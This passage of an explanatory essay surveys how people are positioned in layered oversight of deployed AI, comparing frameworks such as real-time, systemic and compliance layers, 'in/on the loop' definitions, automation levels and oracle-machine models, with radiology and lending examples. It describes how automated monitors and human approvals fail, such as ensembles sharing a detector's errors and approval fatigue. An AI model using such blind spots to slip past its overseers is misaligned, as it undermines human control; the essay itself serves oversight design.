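# How human involvement is represented in layered oversight architectures for deployed AI systems

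## What a layered oversight architecture is and what roles people have in it

Human oversight of AI means that people watch an AI system while it is in use and step in when something goes wrong. A layered oversight architecture combines several checks, automated or human, that monitor a deployed AI system and can intervene in it. A second model may compare its answer with the deployed model's. A user may correct an output immediately, a safety team may review a month of records, and a regulator may take the product off the market. These people differ greatly in what they see and what they can do, but much of the writing on the subject calls them all the "human in the loop".

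Radiology offers a fairly simple example. A patient comes to the emergency department after a fall and has a CT scan of the head. An AI tool analyses the scan, marks regions that may be bleeding, gives a probability, and may move the scan up the radiologist's worklist. A radiologist then reads the images, accepts or ignores the marks, and signs the report.

Tools of this kind both miss bleeds and raise false alarms. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* gives figures for three of them over more than 15 months of routine use. One tool processed 1,071 scans, of which 283 showed bleeding. It missed 19 of those (a false-negative rate of 6.7%) and flagged 60 of the 788 scans without bleeding (a false-positive rate of 7.6%). Radiologists also missed some bleeds that the AI tools caught, so neither is a perfect check on the other.

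In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide a layered oversight architecture into a task layer and an oversight layer. The task layer is the AI system, the people working with it and the organisation in which they work. In a hospital that uses an AI detection tool, this layer consists of the tool, the radiologists and emergency doctors, and the hospital's protocols and image archive. The oversight layer is the people, tools and rules that monitor the task layer and intervene in it. In the hospital, it includes a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, a clinical safety officer who watches for drift (a change in the tool's performance over time), the software that records diagnoses for them, and the working hours set aside for oversight. An overseer is a person whose assigned job is to monitor an AI system and intervene when needed. The job must be assigned because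 Gaube and colleagues define oversight as deliberate. They consider it effective only to the extent that it makes harm rarer or less severe.

Software can do part of the monitoring. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor made of five separately trained models that read the same scan as a commercial detector. A radiologist can rely more on the detector when more of the five models agree with it. On a test set of 2,919 scans, the detector was wrong 592 times, and in 138 of those cases, nearly a quarter, all five models agreed with it. Most of those 138 scans showed either extremely faint bleeds or features that look a lot like blood. An automated monitor can therefore make the same mistakes as the system it checks, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

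### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues split the oversight layer further, into at least three. Their worked example for head CT sets out who acts in each.

| Oversight layer | Who acts | What they see | How quickly | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Radiologists reporting the scans | The tool's flags and scores for one scan, beside the images and the patient's history | Continuously, while they read | Override or ignore an output, get a second opinion, alert other doctors |
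| Systemic | Senior radiologists, clinical safety teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports across many scans | Weekly or monthly, and after an incident or a software update | Retrain the tool, restrict or suspend it, change protocols and training |
| Compliance | Regulators, compliance officers, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, adverse-event reports, patients' legal claims | At periodic audits, and after serious incidents | Require retraining, restrict use, withdraw certification |

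The real-time layer in the table responds faster than the systemic layer but sees fewer cases. For example, a radiologist in the real-time layer sees that the tool has mistaken a calcification for blood and corrects the report, which keeps that patient safe. But the tool may be making the same mistake on every scan from a newly installed machine, and a radiologist who reads a handful of those scans has little chance of noticing. A safety team in the systemic layer that looks at a month of overrides might well notice, though too late for the patients already scanned.

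Escalation connects the layers by passing a case from an automated check or a lower layer to a person or a higher layer. This only works if the lower layer keeps a record. If radiologists ignore bad flags without recording them, the safety team has nothing to count. Gaube and colleagues list incomplete logging among the ways systemic oversight fails.

The framework describes the compliance layer less consistently. In its general definition, compliance staff monitor "in real-time", but in the head CT example they work from scheduled audits and incident notices. The second description is more believable for a regulator.

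One person can have roles in two layers. The reporting radiologist belongs to the task layer because she makes the diagnosis, and to the real-time oversight layer because she catches the tool's errors.

### Why "in the loop" means so many things

Most authors describe these positions with prepositions, as in "human in the loop". Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Let Me Take Over* that the loop may come from control theory, where a controlled system keeps measuring itself and adjusting towards a desired state. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, the person authorises an action with grave consequences; and in machine learning, the person supplies labels and feedback from which a model learns.

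Definitions of human-in-the-loop conflict. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group defined it as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system" (quoted in the law firm Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*), which a person could satisfy without ever intervening. For Methnani and colleagues, the person in the loop must actually influence every decision cycle. *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI* uses both senses, since its definition says humans "can intervene" but its example has a physician review the diagnosis and decide. Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, use the term for any human input with an operational effect on a model's development, deployment, supervision or governance, which would include labelling training images years earlier.

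"On the loop" usually refers to a supervisor who can step in, but *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) reserves it for the supervision of low-risk systems, which specifies the stakes but not the person's position. The use of "over the loop" is even less consistent. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), a guide from Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, uses the term for someone who supervises and can take over when the AI meets something unexpected, as with GPS navigation. Most other authors would call that role "on the loop".

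Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *Preposition Salad*, blame academia, government and industry for never having defined how people should oversee these systems. Their scheme has five positions relative to the loop: in, on, over, under and along. Having more terms helps a little, provided everyone adopts the same ones. In Lazaros and colleagues' summary, the AI controls or influences the behaviour of a person "under" the loop, while a person "along" the loop works in parallel with the AI.

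In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would rather drop the loop metaphor for deployed decision systems because they think it confuses an information loop with a control loop. Someone whom colleagues keep "in the loop" receives news but isn't expected to act on it. In a control loop, sensors send readings to a controller, which sends instructions back. Decision systems have no such return path, they argue, and the person "in the loop" may have no effect on anything.

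They also explain why the vagueness persists. Some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only where a decision is based solely on automated processing, and the EU's AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, left out many systems in which a human played a role. Organisations therefore had a reason to mention a human but no particular reason to explain what the human did. They call this kind of reassurance "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

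The claim about the return path is probably too strong. Systemic oversight of the head CT tool is a return path, because radiologists' overrides go into a log, a safety team reads it, and the vendor retrains the tool. Gaube and colleagues model oversight as a feedback loop. But the path is slow and exists only where somebody has built it, and readers can't tell from the phrase "human in the loop" whether anybody has.

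### A taxonomy based on causes

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, keep the familiar terms but define them by what would happen if the person did nothing. They start from a process that ends in an output, such as a decision, a score or a piece of text. Their definitions are roughly as follows.

- A person is a **human-in-the-loop** with respect to a process if no run of that process can effectively produce an output without the person's contribution.
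- A person is a **human-on-the-loop** with respect to a process if every default run produces an output without them, and there is some possible run in which they prevent, modify or override that output or the process itself.

Baum and Laux call the contribution of a human in the loop constitutive, comparing it to a gate, and that of a human on the loop corrective, comparing it to a switch. When someone on the loop intervenes, they become necessary for the output they change, so the two positions can feel alike in the moment. They differ because the process produces all its other outputs without that person's help, in default runs where nobody outside the process intervenes.

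For the head CT tool, the radiologist's role depends on the process being considered. She must sign every report before it leaves the department, so she is in the loop for the report. If the tool reorders the worklist by itself and she can change the order back, she is on the loop for the worklist. Baum and Laux make the same point with a car whose driver has a different role in each of three processes. The car changes lanes only if the driver confirms, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react.

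Baum and Laux define an overseer as a person who is systematically prepared to monitor a process, and in a position to intervene in it, so as to substantially reduce the risks that the AI creates. They conclude that oversight is always an on-the-loop role. Being in the loop gives a person a causal position in the process, but oversight requires more than that. A doctor who approves every output without looking at it is in the loop but isn't overseeing the AI, even though approving every output looks like tighter control.

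The radiologist both writes the report and checks the tool. Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles, but they treat this as a design problem. Making the diagnosis keeps her engaged and familiar with the cases, but it may also make her lose the critical distance she needs to check the tool. Where no second person is available on the spot, Baum and Laux recommend putting someone independent in the systemic or compliance layer. Independence is therefore a separate argument for layers, in addition to speed and breadth.

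### When the person acts, and whose judgement it is

Baum and Laux divide on-the-loop involvement by timing. In synchronous oversight, a person monitors the system during operation and can intervene at once. In asynchronous oversight, a person reviews logs or audits later, and any correction affects future behaviour. Oversight is synchronous if the person can act before an output takes effect, however long the review takes. For example, it is still synchronous if a hospital holds back a day's outputs until someone has reviewed the batch.

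Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, studied a case of asynchronous oversight for three months. Eight university tutors reviewed anonymised conversations between a learning assistant and 159 statistics students, and each tutor commented on at least five conversations a week. The course staff used the comments to update the assistant only once, because the lecturer first wanted to check the quality of the comments. The tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered. On a strict reading of the causal definition, their doubt was justified, because for most of the term their comments could not change what the assistant did.

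Anticipatory oversight, which means setting limits beforehand, is the hardest of the three modes to tell apart from ordinary engineering, since every design choice constrains what a system does later. Baum and Laux separate the two using the EU AI Act's distinction between a provider, the body that develops an AI system, and a deployer, the body that uses it in its own work. The provider's responsibility lasts as long as the system is in service. Within that period, the deployer goes through shorter cycles of setting the system up, running it and inspecting the results. A limit counts as anticipatory oversight rather than design if someone sets it for a live system in a particular place of use and can revise it after seeing what happened.

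This mode matters most for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions with software tools. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine the head of a research group whose agent sorts her email, drafts replies and declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. Approving each one would take up the time she meant to save. So she writes down rules, values and conditions for escalation, lets the agent work, then reads the record and revises the rules. Baum, Kiener and colleagues link this mode to Singh and Szajnfarber's "over the loop", a term that Singapore uses very differently.

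Baum and Laux also distinguish complementary arrangements, in which the overseer forms a judgement independently of the system, from hybrid ones, in which the system partly forms that judgement. The test is whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgement by other means. A judge who weighs a risk score against her own reading of the case could have, so the arrangement is complementary. It is hybrid for a surgeon who can see tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality display.

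Either kind of judgement can go with either causal position. In the most troubling combination Baum and Laux describe, an intensive-care clinician supervises an early-warning system on the loop. After long use, she has absorbed the system's way of recognising danger and still uses it when she overrides an alert. She can stop the system at any time, but she may no longer notice the cases it overlooks. Something similar could happen to a radiologist who has read scans with the tool's markings for years. They admit that the distinction is a matter of degree and leave open how to measure it.

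### Approval, timed veto and watching

A few borderline arrangements show how well the causal test works. Suppose a hospital allows the head CT tool to alert the neurosurgeons directly.

In one version, the alert waits until a radiologist approves it. This is an approval gate, a point at which the system waits for a person's approval before it acts, and it puts the radiologist in the loop. In another version, a timed veto, the alert goes out after sixty seconds unless the radiologist cancels it, which puts her on the loop. The usual ten-level scale of automation lists these as adjacent steps, five and six, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role differs in kind between them. The difference is clear when the radiologist is absent, because the design then determines which error can occur. The approval gate holds back every alert, so a patient may wait with an untreated bleed, while the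 timed veto sends every alert, including false ones.

A radiologist may watch an alert go by, judge it correct and do nothing. If the alert needed her endorsement, she was acting as a gate, however routine the endorsement had become. Otherwise, her decision had no causal effect on that alert. Baum and Laux still count such watching as a large part of good oversight, because she would have stopped a bad alert. In practice, however, an attentive radiologist who lets a correct alert pass leaves the same record as an inattentive one who never saw it, and the difference would show only if an alert were wrong.

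The taxonomy classifies all of these easily, but a half-second veto window is more difficult. There is a possible run in which the person cancels in time, and the definition requires nothing more. Baum and Laux say of emergency braking that the human is "not meaningfully" a synchronous supervisor. This is surely right, but "meaningfully" adds a condition that the definition does not include.

### What the taxonomy leaves out

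That gap is partly deliberate. Baum and Laux describe causal positions and leave the quality of oversight to further requirements. They concede that there is no settled measure of "safe enough", so "substantially" in their definition of an overseer has no threshold. They propose definitions for clearer usage rather than survey how other authors use the terms. They also cover only systems in operation, which excludes the people who label training data, whose work is one of the three origins of the term "human in the loop".

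A bigger weakness is that the definitions depend on which process one picks out. A company could truthfully say that a person is in the loop for some small step, while the decision that people care about is made without that person. Someone applying the definitions would notice this only if they asked which process the company meant.

People in the same causal position can also differ in what they see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists positions a person may hold around an agent, including approving a plan, confirming a transaction, and inspecting the finished work. Someone who approves a high-level plan is a gate but cannot catch a wrong detail in a later step. Someone who sees every tool call (each action the agent requests, such as running a command or sending a message) is also a gate but may overlook the one that matters among hundreds. For this reason, designers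 often put an automated check in front of these people, typically a classifier, which is a model that sorts actions into categories such as "allow" and "block". The check's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks or flags.

A person's causal position also doesn't reflect her workload. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the person overseeing an agent is often its user, who must judge whether each step is accurate and safe while trying to finish a task of her own. After enough requests for approval, she develops approval fatigue and her attention declines, but her causal position is the same at the two-hundredth request as at the first.

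## Fixed stages and continuous participation

The causal definitions of "in the loop" and "on the loop" specify whether an output needs a person, but not how the person and the machine divide the work or how often it passes between them. Engineers and psychologists have modelled this in two main ways. Stage models divide a task into steps and specify how much of each step the machine does. Models of joint activity start from what the person and the machine need from each other while they work. The choice of model affects the design, because a designer who divides a task into steps will tend to assign the person to one of them and leave her there.

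### Ten levels and four stages

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles from a distance. They proposed ten levels of automation at a time when most people thought of a system as either automated or not. Later authors have copied and reworded the list many times. The usual version is roughly as follows.

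| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if she asks |
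| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person |

The list combines three different measures in a single scale. Levels two to four differ in how many options the person sees. Levels five and six, the approval gate and the timed veto, concern permission. Levels seven to nine differ only in what the person finds out afterwards, so it isn't obvious that a system at level nine is more automated than one at level seven. It may just report less.

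Critics complained that the list didn't tell designers how to use it. Sheridan replied in his later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that he and Verplank never intended it as design guidance.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) aims to help designers decide how much of a system to automate. It divides the work into four kinds of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer picks a level for each, from fully manual to fully automatic. The main consideration is how the choice will affect the performance of the people involved, followed by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision.

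For example, suppose one hospital uses the head CT tool only to mark scans, while another also lets it alert the neurosurgeons unless the radiologist vetoes the alert within a set time. The levels below are rough judgements.

| Stage | Tool that only marks scans | Tool that also sends alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: every head CT goes to the tool automatically | High: the same |
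| Analysing it | Medium: the tool marks possible bleeds, and the radiologist reads the images too | Medium: the same |
| Deciding | Low: the radiologist decides whether the neurosurgeons need to know | High: the tool decides that a scan warrants an alert |
| Acting | Low: the radiologist phones them | High: the alert goes out unless the radiologist cancels it |

A single level for the whole tool would not show that the two hospitals differ only in the last two rows. Assigning a level to each row improves on the 1978 list and lets a designer debate each row separately.

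The profile does not show the order of steps or whether they are repeated. Some radiologists might read the images before looking at the tool's marks, while others look at the marks first. Both get "medium" for analysis, although a radiologist who sees the marks first may search the rest of the scan less carefully. She may also notice a mark, go back to the images, pull up an older scan and change her mind, and the profile would still represent all of that as one stage.

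Parasuraman and colleagues called their four stages a simplification, noted that the stages overlap in time, and allowed that people might coordinate them in cycles of perception and action. Many later users of the model left out these qualifications.

### Joint work and interdependence analysis

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich found that the popular table keeps only the column for what the computer does from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report. The original also had a column for what the person does, with arrows between the two. Informing the person is an exchange that works only if someone is there to receive the information and knows what to do with it, but the popular version makes it look like a property of the machine.

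Their other objection is that a level describes a single moment. The computer may be recommending and the person choosing at one moment, but they will swap roles many times over an hour of work, and what each can do will depend on what the other did a few minutes earlier. A list of levels cannot express that dependence.

Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich therefore propose to base the design on the dependence itself, which they call coactive design. Its main tool is interdependence analysis. The designer breaks a task into subtasks and lists the capacities each one needs, such as seeing an obstacle or judging whether a surface will hold. For each capacity, the designer grades whoever might do the work as able to do it alone, able but not fully reliable, able only with help, or unable. The designer also grades whether help from everyone else would be impossible, indispensable, or useful only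 for making the work more reliable or more efficient.

The resulting table shows where the parties need each other, and each such place creates requirements of three kinds.

- Observability means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's state, knowledge and intentions.
- Predictability means that each party's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around them.
- Directability means that each party can influence what the other does.

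One example is a walking robot that has to decide where to put its feet. On the ten-level scale, either the robot or the operator plans the steps, with some degrees of approval in between. Interdependence analysis instead considers what each can contribute. The robot can quickly plan a whole path of footsteps and keep its balance along it, but it may misjudge a surface. The operator can't balance a robot, but she can often tell from the camera image that a particular block looks loose. The robot makes its plan observable by displaying the footsteps it will take, and it is predictable because it then follows them. It is also directable, because the operator can drag one doubtful footstep to a better spot and leave the rest alone. Since both can shape the path, it would be hard to say which of them planned it.

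The same questions are useful for the head CT tool. Its marks and probability scores provide some observability. A radiologist who has learned that it confuses calcifications with blood can predict some of its mistakes. But if she can only ignore a bad mark, she has very little directability, because she can't tell the tool that the bright spot is a calcification and have it look again. The stage profile had no row that would show this limitation.

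Interdependence analysis also has limitations. It takes a lot of work because the table grows with every subtask and every party, and it requires knowing what each party can do, which people often don't know about a new AI system. It is also better at describing cooperation than authority. If the operator and the robot disagree about a footstep, a requirement that each can direct the other doesn't settle whose choice prevails. That may be acceptable between colleagues, but an overseer needs the final say, and a designer who has made everything mutually directable still has to decide which decisions the overseer has it on.

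### The dispute over whether to keep the levels

A 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* took up the argument, opening with a paper by David Kaber, an industrial engineer who defended levels. According to Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Kaber agreed that individual experiments on levels give inconsistent results, and that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. He argued for keeping the levels anyway because they are convenient and researchers have nothing better to offer designers.

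In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) proposes describing levels of automation in more detail. For example, he would extend each level of driving automation set by SAE, an engineering standards body, with an account of how it affects the driver's performance, workload and awareness of the situation, both in normal driving and when something goes wrong.

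Jamieson and Skraaning, who had studied operators of complex industrial processes in realistic simulators for about twenty years, thought that more detail would not fix a faulty concept. Their main target was a meta-analysis that is still probably the best evidence for stage models, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014). It pooled 18 experiments and compared them by degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes over later stages or does more within a stage. Higher degrees went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with worse performance when the automation failed. This decline seemed to occur mostly when the machine moved from analysing information to selecting actions. If that is right, designers who want people to be able to take over should be wary of automating past the second stage,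 information analysis.

Jamieson and Skraaning found that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and in one of those four the participants were military personnel doing a task outside their expertise. Routine performance rose with automation in one of the four, fell in another and showed no relation in the other two. In their own experiment, with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator, performance and workload showed no relation to the level of automation. The operators' awareness of the situation improved as automation increased, which is the opposite of what the trade-off predicts.

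This is weaker evidence against the trade-off than it may seem. The figures are rank correlations over a handful of automation levels, so they can take only a few values (with two levels, only 1, 0 or −1), and a zero may mean only that a small experiment found no significant difference. Jamieson and Skraaning also have doubts about the ranking method, which they took from the meta-analysis. They do show that the support for the trade-off came largely from students doing laboratory tasks after a few hours of training, and an engineer working on a power station would want stronger evidence.

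They also report that several airlines wrote policies defining levels of cockpit automation as a strict hierarchy, then abandoned them because pilots switch the autopilot, autothrottle and other functions on and off independently, in combinations that don't line up on one scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a software architect who had spent five or six meetings reviewing the concept of levels with colleagues asked whether anyone in the room found it useful, and nobody did.

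Jamieson and Skraaning's own design work on highly automated nuclear plants raised two questions that research on levels of automation hadn't addressed. One was whether operators should deal with many small automated agents, one for each part of the plant, or with a single agent that speaks for all of them. The other was whether the exchange between an operator and an agent should be private or heard by the whole crew. Choosing a level from one to ten doesn't settle either question, and both would be familiar to anyone who now supervises a team of AI agents.

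In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the stages he had helped devise. He argued that researchers could meet some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying the trade-off model in some respects and elaborating it in others. According to Kaber's summary of the paper, these changes were needed partly because people's responses don't change smoothly from one level to the next. Slides from NASA summarize the practical core of the defence: a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, and transparency can reduce those problems by helping people keep track of what is going on.

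That remedy is very close to what Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich call observability, so the two camps may disagree less about what to build than about how to describe it. The defenders also complain, reasonably, that critics of levels have proposed many alternatives, but none of those in Kaber's review has experimental support comparable even to the 18 experiments that Jamieson and Skraaning found inadequate. Jamieson and Skraaning, themselves critics, warn that teamwork or trust could become another single idea that closes off design options.

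Kaber later proposed using levels at the start of a project, when engineers are sketching which functions a machine could take over, and coactive design once they have a planned workflow and some data on what each party can do. The engineers would then keep studying interdependence with prototypes and in operation. This seems sensible, though he doesn't report a test of it. It also suggests that levels are useful as a quick first description of a system that doesn't exist yet, but become less useful once there is a real workflow to look at.

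### Counting the questions that a machine asks

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) takes a more mathematical approach. It examines the questions a machine sends to a person and what the answers can change, rather than stages. It uses tools from computability theory, the study of which problems a program can solve.

They model a person and a machine together as an oracle machine, a program that can pause, pass a question to an outside source (the oracle, here the person), and carry on with the answer. Despite the name, they don't assume that she is wise or even consistent, and she may answer the same question differently when she is tired. The developer can't know her answers in advance and has to build a program that makes good use of whatever she says.

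Some questions that a program asks a person are only for show, so Chiodo and colleagues define a "real query" as one where different answers leave different sets of final outputs possible from that point on. A query isn't real if the program ignores the answer or if every answer leads to the same results. The person can also press an emergency stop, which ends the run with no output, but Chiodo and colleagues do not count stopping as one of the possible outputs.

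A loan application illustrates the three arrangements that follow from this. Suppose the applicant has a steady job but recently moved to the country and has no credit history there.

In the simplest design, the program calculates a score, decides to refuse a loan, and shows the refusal to a loan officer. She can let it through or stop the run, but she cannot change it to an approval. Chiodo and colleagues call this trivial monitoring. The program computes a total function, which gives an output for every possible input. If *x* is the application and *g* is the program's rule, the decision is *g*(*x*), regardless of who the officer is.

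In endpoint action, the program turns the application *x* into a single question, *q*(*x*), and the officer's answer is the decision. The question might be a file with the score, the applicant's salary and three possible offers. If *f* stands for the way the officer answers questions, the output is *f*(*q*(*x*)). This is a many-one reduction because the program produces only one question and does nothing further with the answer. "Many" means that different applications can lead to the same question, in which case the officer can't tell the applicants apart.

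In involved interaction, the program asks questions during the work, and each answer can change what it asks next. It finds that the credit history is missing and asks the officer what to use instead, a question Chiodo and colleagues suggest. The officer proposes rent payments. The program finds a two-month gap in the rent records and asks whether it matters. She replies that the applicant was moving between countries at the time, and the program continues. Nobody could have listed all the questions beforehand, because the one about the gap arose only from her choice of rent. This is a Turing reduction, in which a program may consult the oracle as often as it needs to and use the answers in further calculation.

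Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, in which a system can consult a person repeatedly, partly for a mathematical reason. Every many-one reduction, which asks one final question, is also a Turing reduction, which can ask several, but some problems can be solved only by the second kind. A design that can keep asking a person questions can therefore solve more problems than one that asks the same person a single question at the end. Chiodo and colleagues accept that real people get tired and that small biases can build up over a long exchange.

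Unlike the levels, the scheme captures whether a person's answers can affect the result at all. But it has some odd consequences, the most serious of which concerns stopping. Because a stop doesn't count as an output, an officer who can only block decisions is "trivial" even if she blocks half of all loans, though an applicant whose loan she blocks would surely call that an outcome. Chiodo and colleagues do say that stopping a machine can be a crucial safety role, but they still place trivial monitoring on the loop. Baum and Laux would put the same officer in the loop if no decision could leave the bank without her approval, so the two definitions disagree about an ordinary approval gate.

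The number of questions on the screen is also a poor guide to whether participation is continuous. Suppose the program asks the officer the same twenty yes-or-no questions about every application. This is mathematically equivalent to asking one question at the end with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible answers, even though it feels like a conversation. Most officers could manage twenty questions, but none could choose from a list of a million options. Chiodo and colleagues note this difference and conclude that people "do not operate like abstract oracles".

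A question can matter even if it doesn't count as real. In their example, a machine has to find the sum of two unknown whole numbers. It first asks whether the first number is even, and the answer doesn't rule out any value of the sum. It then asks whether the second number is even, and the two answers together show whether the sum is odd or even. Only the second question counts as real, although it would have been useless without the first. Anyone who wants to know how much a person contributes must therefore analyse the whole program, which a bank's auditor may not have access to.

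The credit agency SCHUFA gives German banks scores that predict whether an applicant will repay, and the banks decide whether to lend. On paper this is endpoint action. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice treated the score itself as an automated decision because the bank relied on it so heavily. Chiodo and colleagues say the arrangement had reverted to trivial monitoring, since a bank that accepts everyone above a threshold and refuses everyone below it is just applying a total function.

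This is a sensible reading of the case, but it doesn't quite fit Chiodo and colleagues' definition. They define a real query by the answers a person could give, and a deferential bank clerk could still have said no. Their formalism classifies designs, so it doesn't capture the conduct that the court was looking at. They believe involved interaction would have protected SCHUFA, because a person can't simply approve an open question. That may be true, but a busy clerk could still paste the same reply into every box.

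### Responsibility and explainability

Chiodo and colleagues also claim that the trade-off between explainability and responsibility is unavoidable. A program that asks the officer questions has to use terms she understands, so each question reveals something about what the program is doing at that point. One large black box becomes a chain of smaller ones, with readable exchanges in between. When the only human decision comes at the end, it is clear who made it. But the longer the chain, the harder it is to say who caused a bad result, because the officer's answers affect what the program does next and its questions affect how she sees the case.

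The claim has some merit, but "unavoidable" is too strong. The paper argues for the claim but doesn't derive it from its definitions, which measure neither explainability nor responsibility. Its model also suggests a way to separate the two. An oracle machine is deterministic apart from the oracle's answers, so an investigator who has the log can rerun the loan application with one answer changed.

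This works well with a fixed list of twenty questions, because the other nineteen answers are on record. It works less well when later questions depend on earlier answers. If the officer had proposed phone bills instead of rent, the program would have asked her a question it never actually asked, and the investigator could only guess at her reply. The problem therefore comes more from this dependence than from the number of questions. A bank that uses a fixed list could gain a fair amount of explainability and lose little of its ability to trace a mistake, provided its program always gives the same output for the same input, which many language models don't.

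The clear responsibility at the other end of the trade-off is also less valuable than it sounds. An officer who signs off on a score she can't interpret is easy to identify afterwards, but that doesn't mean she could have done better. Chiodo and colleagues worry about this kind of scapegoating.

One proposal for long exchanges is to borrow from British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Some of the workers who fell ill had breathed in asbestos under several employers, and doctors couldn't tell which employer's fibres had caused the disease. The courts held each employer liable for materially increasing the risk, and sometimes divided the damages by length of exposure, so that an employer responsible for 30% of the exposure paid 30% of the damages. A court could treat the software company, the bank and the officer in a similar way. It is uncertain whether judges would accept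 the analogy, and legal scholars have criticised the original decisions. But if courts can divide responsibility without a complete causal account, a victim could still hold someone to account when the exchange is hard to untangle. The trade-off is better understood as a tendency that gets stronger as exchanges become longer and more adaptive.

### The oversight cycle, and when a sequence is enough

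So far the person has been helping to produce a result. Gaube and colleagues instead model what an overseer does over time, as a control loop with four steps. The overseer monitors the task layer, assesses the risk against the goals of oversight, decides whether and how to intervene, and carries out any intervention. An intervention changes the task layer, and therefore what the overseer sees when the loop starts again.

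In the head CT example, a radiologist notices a false alarm, judges that it could harm the patient, decides to override it, and changes the report. A clinical safety officer follows the same steps, using a dashboard instead of a scan. She sees a pattern of false alarms and considers how many patients are getting unnecessary treatment. A governance committee then restricts the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead suspends it for the rest and informs the vendor.

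The four steps closely resemble the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues. Monitoring is a way of acquiring information, assessing risk is a way of analysing it, and deciding and intervening correspond to the last two stages. Gaube and colleagues have in effect arranged the stages in a loop and applied them to the overseer's work. Sheridan's five functions of a supervisor, from planning to learning, form a similar loop. The two kinds of model can therefore be combined, since a designer can still ask how far to automate each step of the loop. The five-model monitor, for instance, automates part of the first step and leaves the other steps to the radiologist.

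The circle also helps locate failures. Gaube and colleagues list conditions for monitoring and intervention. To monitor, the overseer must have access to the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she must be able to act, and a suitable action must be available and practicable at that moment. A safety officer may spot a dangerous pattern within a day but still fail because only a committee that meets once a month can suspend the tool, yet a stage diagram would show her as a working check.

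This example also shows a weakness of the cycle diagram, which looks the same whether the loop takes two seconds or two months and so doesn't show whether an intervention will come before the harm. The diagram also places the overseer outside the task and is less suited to people who do the task together with the machine.

Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, try to cover that case. They object to reducing "human-in-the-loop" to "a static checkpoint", and describe the person and the machine as two coupled control loops working on one task. Each takes in information, compares it with a goal, and acts to reduce the difference, and they can help each other at any of these steps. In one example, an algorithm in emergency care predicts the resources a patient's treatment will need. It has the health data, but the staff know that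 the patient doesn't speak the local language and will need more help than the data suggest. If a nurse can only approve or reject the finished prediction, she can't use that knowledge to improve it. Schrills and Franke offer the model as a design heuristic and leave its predictions for others to test.

Most real arrangements contain some back-and-forth, but a fixed sequence is still an adequate description when the machine can gather everything the person needs before it asks her, and when her answer doesn't raise a new question. Renewing a small loan for a customer with a long record may well be like that, and drawing it as a continuous partnership would only obscure who made the decision. The newcomer without a credit history is different, because the officer's first answer determines what the bank has to find out next.

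The 2019 Notre-Dame fire, which Chiodo and colleagues also discuss, shows what can happen when a design assumes a fixed sequence and events don't follow it. The alarm was supposed to go from a detector to an employee, who would send a guard to check the attic before anyone called the fire brigade. The message read "fire" but didn't give the exact location, and the guard climbed to the attic of the sacristy next door. The employee, on his third day in the job, then called his manager and couldn't reach him. By the time the manager had called back and sent the guard up the right stairs, more than thirty minutes had passed since the first alarm, and the cathedral's attic was ablaze. Each step depended on the previous one going well. The employee needed a way to handle an unclear answer, including permission to call the fire brigade without waiting for a clear one.

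Even a sequence that suits the task describes only what people are supposed to do. At the Melbourne Cricket Ground in 2025, an AI scanner flagged two men for a manual search, but staff let them in without passing a metal-detecting wand over them, and both had guns. "Scan, then search" describes the check on one visitor well, but staff may gradually stop taking a scanner's alarms seriously if nearly all of them are false. A supervisor would notice that only by watching the gate over many matches.

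## Approval before each action

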